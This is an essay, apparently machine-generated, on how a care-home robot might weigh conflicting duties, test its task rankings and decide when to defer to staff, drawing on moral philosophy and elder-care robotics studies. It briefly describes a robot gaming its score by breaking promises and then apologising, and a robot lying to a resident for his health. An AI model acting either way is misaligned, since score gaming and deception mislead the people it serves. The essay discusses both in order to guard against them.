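A robot can act without ranking every pair of tasks. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. The robot could therefore discard any task that another task beats under all acceptable weights, and choose freely among the rest. With the ranges above, finding the nurse beats every other task, so the robot goes for the nurse first. Bringing the book then beats recharging, so the robot can choose either the book or the reminder. But if the designer also accepted a harm weight of 3, the nurse and the book would be unranked too, and the robot could leave the resident in distress. The method works only if people agree on reasonable limits for the weights, though they need not agree on exact values.

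Chang disagrees with Sen about options between which no relation holds, and thinks nothing can make a choice between them objectively rational. When options are instead on a par, a person may choose either, and can create a new reason to stay with one by committing to it. A robot that remembers the result of a coin toss does something similar, though it is doubtful that the toss gives it a reason in Chang's sense.

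Choosing any unbeaten option can lead to a worse outcome over a series of choices. Suppose the robot could give the reminder at once but decides to bring the book, then changes its mind halfway there and gives the reminder after all. The late reminder is slightly worse than a prompt one, because the man has been in pain for longer, but it may still be neither better nor worse than bringing the book. Both choices were permissible, yet the result is worse than what the robot could have had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with Raz's careers. Somebody might switch from one career to the other and back, accept a slightly worse version each time, and finally pay to return to where she began.

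Broome answers that choosing the book over the prompt reminder also means choosing it over anything worse than the prompt reminder. A person may change her mind later, but she has to disown the earlier choice. A designer can turn this into a rule that the robot records the tasks it has turned down and does not switch to anything worse than one of them. This rules out the late reminder. The rule needs an exception for when the book is no longer possible, or the robot would refuse to give the man any reminder at all. It also has to stop applying when the facts change, for example if his pain becomes severe.

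Caspar Hare raised another puzzle, about risk. Suppose the robot must choose between two plans before it knows where the man is, and he is equally likely to be in either place.

| | Man in the lounge | Man in his room |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Gentler reminder | Book, slightly sooner |
| Plan Y | Book | Reminder |

Plan X is certain to bring a small improvement on one of the original tasks. Yet wherever the man is, plan X's result is not better than plan Y's, because a small improvement does not make a reminder better than the book or the book better than a reminder. Hare recommends plan X, and the method of acceptable weights leads to the same choice. Plan X ranks higher under any set of weights because both plans offer an even chance of a reminder or a book, and plan X adds a little to each.

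### What a total leaves out

Even when one task is clearly better, the robot may owe something to the person it has let down. Ross says that when we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and we have a duty to make it up to the person we promised. Philosophers call these leftover feelings and duties the moral remainder.

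Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), argued that conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. Someone who finds out which of two conflicting beliefs is false drops it without regret, but if they act on one of two conflicting obligations, the other can still bind them. Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that such conflicts do not show that the rules themselves are inconsistent. On her account, a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could obey all of them. She also argued that the guilt that follows a dilemma gives us a reason to arrange our lives so that fewer arise.

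Critics answer that regret is appropriate in such cases but guilt is not, since the person did nothing wrong. A sense of loss is also poor evidence that options are incomparable. James Griffin points out that people can miss what they gave up even when they clearly prefer what they chose. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. The two outcomes may be equally bad, yet nobody would expect her to feel that choosing had settled the matter.

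The remainder is a separate objection to using only a total. When the robot goes for the nurse, the table subtracts 2 for the broken promise and gives a total of 5, which does not show who was promised what. Doing the man a favour worth 2 would restore the total, but the woman would still have no book and no apology. The promise was owed to her in particular, which is an example of what Ross calls the "highly personal character of duty". In a second version of his 1,000-unit example, breaking your promise to A would produce the 1,001 units for A instead of B. Ross thinks you should still do what you promised, because A has a claim to that particular service. By the same reasoning, the care robot should not bring the woman a slightly better book unless she agrees.

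A designer could have the robot store the remainder as a new task. When the robot breaks or postpones its promise to the woman, it would record her name, what it promised and why it failed. The new task would be to apologise, explain and ask whether she still wants the book. Even if the robot helped somebody else, the task would stay on its list until it repaired the wrong or the woman released it from the duty. This would give the robot something like Ross's duty of reparation, which is not among its original five duties.

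If the robot gained more points for apologizing than it lost for breaking a promise, it could raise its score by breaking promises and then apologizing, much like the robot nanny at the pond. The designer should instead subtract points for as long as the wrong remains unrepaired, and award none for repairing it.

A robot that plans ahead would still treat the apology as part of the compensation for breaking a promise. An example from Lucas and Comstock shows what is wrong with this, though they use it to illustrate an objection to their own view. John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make them even. George is offended because John does not seem to understand what friendship is. The woman might feel much the same if she learned that the robot had included her apology in its calculation before making her wait.

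Storing the remainder therefore answers part of the objection. The woman gets her explanation and probably her book, which may be all she wants from a machine. The robot feels no remorse, so if she thinks an apology without remorse is worthless, the care home's staff should apologise instead. Some wrongs also cannot be repaired, such as when a resident dies while the robot is helping someone else. Staff could still follow Marcus's advice and use the robot's record of conflicts to prevent new ones, perhaps by having it promise the book "by four, unless somebody needs urgent help". But the robot can do all this only because it keeps information that its utility numbers do not contain.

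### Rewriting duties as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that numbers can represent even these duties. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that one can restate any plausible set of moral verdicts as a ranking of outcomes in which the right act always produces the highest-ranked outcome. Philosophers call this "consequentializing".

The method begins by counting the act as part of its outcome. If the robot brings the promised book, the outcome includes a kept promise, and the designer can rank it higher for that reason. The example based on Ross does this by deducting 200 points for breaking a promise.

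To capture some duties, a designer has to score outcomes differently for each robot. Suppose the care robot could stop another robot from breaking two promises by breaking one of its own. If every broken promise subtracts 2 points, the care robot should break its promise, because doing so loses 2 points and prevents a loss of 4. Many people would say that it should keep its promise. The designer can get this result by having each robot count only its own promises, but the two robots then rank the same outcomes differently. This gives up one advantage of a single scale, which was that everyone could use it to identify the best outcome.

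Utility numbers can fit almost any preferences if the outcomes are described in enough detail. They can even fit those of an ethicist who prefers the nurse to the book, the book to the reminder and the reminder to the nurse. The designer could treat "the nurse when the alternative was the book" and "the nurse when the alternative was the reminder" as different outcomes. The three pairs of tasks then give six outcomes, and the designer can assign 1 to each preferred outcome and 0 to each rejected one. A robot that maximises this utility makes the same choice as the ethicist every time.

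Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that a ranking cannot reproduce a moral theory on which all the available acts are sometimes wrong. Some outcome always comes first, or ties for first, so the act that produces it would count as right. A ranking therefore cannot express the view that Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses.

When the method works, it shows that numbers can describe a set of verdicts, but not that they explain or justify those verdicts. The same method would produce utilities for a robot that always did the most harmful thing it could, and nobody would think they justified its behaviour. Ross similarly writes that if right acts also turned out to produce the most good, this would be "interesting but not morally important", because the results would not be what made them right.

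Utilities from this recipe are also useless for new cases, because the designer has to know the right answer before assigning the 1 and the 0. A weighted sum is more informative, because five weights can fit many verdicts and also give answers that people can check in cases nobody has considered. But if those answers matched people's judgments, that would show only that the weights describe those judgments well.

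Lucas and Comstock claim that welfare is the only thing that matters and that it makes an act right, so in their theory an accurate measure of welfare would help to explain a verdict as well as describe it. The care robot's designer makes no such claim, and chose the scores and weights to reflect moral judgments already made. If the woman asks why her book is late, the robot should tell her the reason, which is that another resident needed a nurse. The 5 in the table only records how much the designer thought that need should count.

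## Testing a ranking and deciding when a person should choose

A care home manager who is offered a robot must decide whether to accept how it ranks tasks. An Ethical Turing Test would show whether ethicists agree with the robot, but mostly in cases like those they have already discussed. The checks below are for faults that the test can miss. The first two require only the list of weights, and the others require the robot's software or a simulation.

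1. Turn the weights into prices, such as "one fall counts as much as 300 late meals", and show them to staff, residents and families. The ranking fails if no responsible person will put their name to a price.
2. Halve and double each weight in turn. The ranking fails if this changes a decision about a serious risk while the weight is still within a range that the reviewers find reasonable. A change between two minor errands does not matter.
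3. Search for cycles by comparing tasks in threes. Twenty tasks make 1,140 trios, which a program can check in a moment. The ranking fails if the robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if its first choice depends on the order of the list. A plain weighted sum always passes, but clauses and thresholds may not.
4. Set one grave task against a growing number of small ones. The ranking fails if the small tasks win at a number that the reviewers cannot defend. It also fails if the grave task still wins when it has almost no chance of success.
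5. Replay cases with one fact changed. If removing a promise never changes the robot's choice, its promises have no effect. If two residents with the same needs swap places, the robot should treat each as it treated the other. When 300 varied swaps reveal no fault, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, provided the cases resemble those in the home.

If the robot fails on some kinds of decision, the manager could still accept it for errands and require it to leave those decisions to a person.

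### Three robots outside a bathroom door

These checks test one ranking at a time, so they don't show whether another method would do better. In the preprint *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) compared three methods on the same dilemma. In their simulation, a resident lives alone with a robot that follows them and records their daily activities, which could reveal cognitive problems. The resident tells the robot not to follow them into the bathroom, then stays there longer than usual. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charger.

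The rule-based version must stay out until the resident lifts the instruction. The utilitarian version adds up scores for autonomy, wellbeing and its own availability. The rule-bending version starts with the rules but may break one for somebody's benefit, as people sometimes do at work. It looks up the three most similar cases in a store that an experienced care practitioner has checked. It breaks the rule only if both those cases and its "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10, support doing so. Here the priorities are 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability.

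| Case | Rule-based | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Resident never comes out | Never goes in | Goes in after a long wait | Goes in at about 15 minutes |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Waits | Waits | Goes in needlessly |
| Robot's battery is very low | Does not check | Leaves as soon as it needs charging | Stays as long as it can, charges, then goes to check |
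| Resident has been injured there before | Waits | Shortens its wait, but not by enough | Shortens its wait |

The second and third cases look identical to the robot for the first 20 minutes, so any robot that goes in at 15 minutes will be right in one and wrong in the other. If the lengths of ordinary visits follow a bell curve, about 16% last longer than 15 minutes, and the rule-bending robot would walk in on those.

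The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the weights. The utilitarian robot weights autonomy and wellbeing equally, while the rule-bending robot gives wellbeing much more weight. For the utilitarian robot, going in scores 0.7 on wellbeing and −0.7 for disobedience, a total of 0. Waiting scores 1 for obedience plus a wellbeing score, *W*, which falls towards −1 over time, so waiting stays ahead for a long time. The battery affects both options equally. If wellbeing had three times the weight, going in would total 3 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.4, against 1 + 3*W* for waiting. Going in would lead once *W* fell below about 0.13, which happens shortly before 15 minutes. Ignoring the robot's cap on high totals, changing one weight might have made the utilitarian robot check at about the same time as the rule-bending one.

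A rule with a time limit would have done the same for the rule-based robot, whose rules Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately left incomplete. Their simulation shows that a robot needs some way to respond to a long silence. But it consists of five scripted cases with scoring functions written for the simulator, so it cannot show that rule-bending is the best way or that residents would welcome it. It also leaves out what most carers would do first, knock and ask whether everything is all right.

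### Several principles for one action

A designer can also have a single robot apply several methods to the same action. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present software that does this. The designer describes what each action would cause, how good or bad each consequence is, and what the robot intends. The software then applies three principles:

- The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total, or any that tie for it.
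- The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.
- The principle of double effect, from which Wilson took his means multiplier, forbids bad means outright, among other things.

In one example, a care robot falsely tells the unmotivated Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief, worth −1, but makes him healthy, worth 5. Without the lie, he stays unhealthy, worth −5. The utilitarian principle requires the lie because its total is 4, compared with −5 for not lying. The Pareto principle permits both options because lying is better for his health but worse for his beliefs. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because it uses a harm, the false belief, as the means to his health. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when principles conflict like this, a robot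 can hesitate and ask people what they think is right.

They cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people found difficult. But these two principles disagree whenever each option has some advantage and the totals differ, which covers nearly every conflict of duties. A care robot that asked a person each time would spend nearly all its time asking. It would be better for the robot to ask when one principle requires what another forbids. Mr Smith's robot would then ask, but it would not ask about diverting a runaway trolley from five people to one, because all three principles permit that.

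Agreement among the three principles is weaker evidence than it seems. In another example, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. All three principles permit this. Double effect permits it because that person would die anyway, so the software does not count the throw as a cause of the death. Many people would still want a robot to ask before doing it. The principles also use the same description of the situation, so if the designer forgot to include that Mr Smith might stop trusting the robot, all three assessments would omit it.

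The software can also estimate how likely an action is to be permissible. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot starts out not knowing whether people value cakes or deaths. After it sees people praise a cake and condemn a death, it uses the utilitarian principle to estimate an 80% chance that baking is permissible and a 20% chance that killing is. A 20% chance of being wrong is tolerable for a cake but not for a death, so a robot can't use the same confidence threshold for every action when deciding whether to ask a person.

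In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe a robot that watches an older adult practise sorting pills and uses people's survey answers to decide whether to give false encouragement after a mistake. One set of cases comes from 100 lay responses. Sets for five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, come from 22 valid responses by ethics experts. Each case records only whether the person is sorting acceptably or poorly and whether they are calm or frustrated.

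Somebody chooses the cases in advance. The robot finds the nearest case and picks an action at random, using probabilities from the survey. If 30% of respondents favoured deception in some situation, the robot would deceive people there about 30% of the time. It might tell a patient the truth one day and a falsehood the next, although nothing relevant had changed. It would be better for the robot to ask a carer when respondents are divided. The cases also do not record which pill is in the wrong box, although a misplaced vitamin matters much less than a misplaced heart drug. Chen and colleagues had not yet tested the system with users when they described it.

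### What older people and carers want

The European project ACCOMPANY, which developed a companion robot for older people living alone, asked 123 older people and carers for their views on which decisions a robot should make. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report on the project's 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, family and friends who cared for them, or paid carers. Participants tended to put autonomy ahead of other values, though safety sometimes came first.

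The main exception concerned Louis, a man in one of the project's scenarios. Draper and Sorell (2014) discuss his case in detail in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*. Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Once he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him for days. He still does not want the robot to alert them when he falls.

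In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help anyway. The most common compromise was to give Louis time to get up first, though participants disagreed on how long. Many would let him choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waits and whom it calls, but would not let him switch the alert off. A designer could make the alert a constraint with an adjustable delay, which would be closer to what participants described than a weight on safety. The same arrangement would suit the bathroom, where the robot could stay out and alert someone the resident has chosen.

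Participants were much less willing to let a robot withhold help for the user's own good, as in another scenario where a robot refuses to help a woman called Nina until she says please. They generally opposed such refusals if the older person was mentally capable of making decisions.

Draper and Sorell acknowledge that writing the scenarios to bring out conflicts almost certainly biased the results. Each scenario also gave one user their own robot. The paid carers were less ready than the others to settle conflicts in the older person's favour, and pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among clients. A robot shared by thirty residents would have to do the same, so these findings may overstate how much priority people would give one resident's wishes in a care home.

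### Whether people hold robots to human norms

Experiments by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues suggest that people sometimes expect a robot to act differently from a good human carer. In the first two, with 316 online participants, people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. Malle and Scheutz report three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting kills one person to save them. Participants blamed humans more for acting and robots more for doing nothing.

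The robot's appearance may matter. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes an online study by Malle's group in which only a mechanical-looking robot got more blame for doing nothing. Participants judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. Nationality seems to matter less, since *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

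Other results conflict with this pattern. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites another study by Komatsu and colleagues in which judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with cases from driving, medicine and the military, and found that blame for both humans and machines depended on whether the agent had violated a norm. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the evidence on blame mixed and strongly dependent on context.

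The largest study, *Innocence over utilitarianism*, reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey of about 19,000. It tested a choice between two rescues, so doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. A designer who concluded from Malle's dilemmas that people want robots to save the greater number would have got this case wrong.

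The most relevant finding for a care home, from *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, is that people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine. They allow both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. In experiments on end-of-life care published in 2025, the difference between people's judgments of AI and of doctors depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy. The difference also partly reflected a belief that AI is less competent, so it may shrink if people come to trust the machines more.

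None of this settles what a robot ought to do, since most people could be wrong. But a robot that forced residents to take medication would frighten many of them even if its reasoning were sound, which is a good reason to leave that decision to a person.

### When the robot should ask, defer or refuse

Asking a person takes time and interrupts somebody. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a person would correct a mistake by the robot, and *L* is how bad that mistake would be. If *D* is the harm done by the delay and *B* is the burden on the person, the robot should ask when

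$$pL > D + B.$$

For example, if asking a person has a 20% chance of correcting a mistake worth 10 units, the expected benefit of asking is 2 units. If the interruption lowers utility by 1 unit and a two-minute delay lowers it by 0.5, the robot should ask. If a resident is bleeding and each minute of delay lowers utility by 3 units, the delay alone lowers it by 6, so the robot should act at once.

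The formula also shows why a small margin between two tasks is not enough reason to ask a person. If the tasks are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, but if the margin is small because the robot doesn't know how much pain somebody is in, a mistake could be serious and a question could prevent it. A robot should therefore consider how wrong its estimates might be as well as the gap between the totals.

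| Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Two tasks are close and a mistake would do little harm | Pick one and finish it |
| Two tasks are close because a fact is missing | Ask whoever is likely to know, usually the resident |
| One method requires what another forbids | Ask a member of staff |
| The action cannot be undone and waiting is safe | Leave the decision to a person |
| Waiting could cause harm that cannot be undone | Start helping and call for help at the same time |
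| Someone orders it to force or deceive a resident | Refuse and report the order |

The fifth row needs a limit, because the robot's help might do permanent harm. The robot can bring an emergency kit or stay with somebody who has collapsed, but it should not give an injection that nobody has approved. Refusals also need an exception for a resident's orders about her own life. Based on the ACCOMPANY evidence, a robot should be quicker to refuse orders that would harm other people than orders that are unwise only for the person giving them.

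If thirty residents each visit the bathroom five times a day, and the robot alerts staff after 15 minutes, the 16% of visits that last longer would produce about 24 alerts a day. Nearly all would be false alarms, and staff who get that many will probably stop hurrying to respond. If the robot called through the door first and nine residents in ten answered, only two or three alerts a day would remain. A manager should therefore estimate how often the robot will ask before accepting its rules for asking.

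In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, participants who did not already know the dilemma put more blame on a robot that expressed uncertainty. This is a reason for the robot to ask a specific question, such as "Can the book wait half an hour?", but not to hide its doubts.

People can answer many of these questions in advance. Draper and Sorell recommend making an individual agreement before the robot enters someone's home, which could define what counts as an emergency. They also suggest an "ask-me-later" button, except where a medical need fixes the time. If a resident sets her own bathroom delay during the day, the robot does not have to guess it at night. The agreement should also state what the robot does if nobody answers. Otherwise, a robot that asks an empty nurses' station will leave the resident waiting indefinitely.

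### Who answers for the weights

Draper and Sorell write that a care robot cannot be praised or blamed for its actions, but the public may blame it anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment based on real AI failures. Participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when it had violated a moral norm, but did not attribute more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The paper also discusses Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility.

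In a care home, that operator would often be the nurse who answered the robot's question. Meier, Wylie and Laham found that when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. If the same happens in care homes, a robot that asks more questions could shift blame from the people who chose its weights to a nurse who never saw those weights.

Asaro's view that designers remain responsible is a good starting point, but other people also make decisions. The designer should answer for the scores, the method and any fault that the five checks would have revealed. The manager should answer for accepting the trade-offs between tasks and for deciding when the robot asks a person to choose. The nurse should answer for her reply, judged by what the robot told her and how long she had to decide. Residents can set their own delays and preferences, but signing should not make a resident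 responsible for how the robot ranks her against her neighbours.

This division works only if the home keeps records. Each record should include the weights in use, who approved them and when, the options the robot gave the nurse, and her answer. If a resident turns out to have waited too long, the home can tell whether the cause was a badly set weight, a missing fact or a hurried answer.
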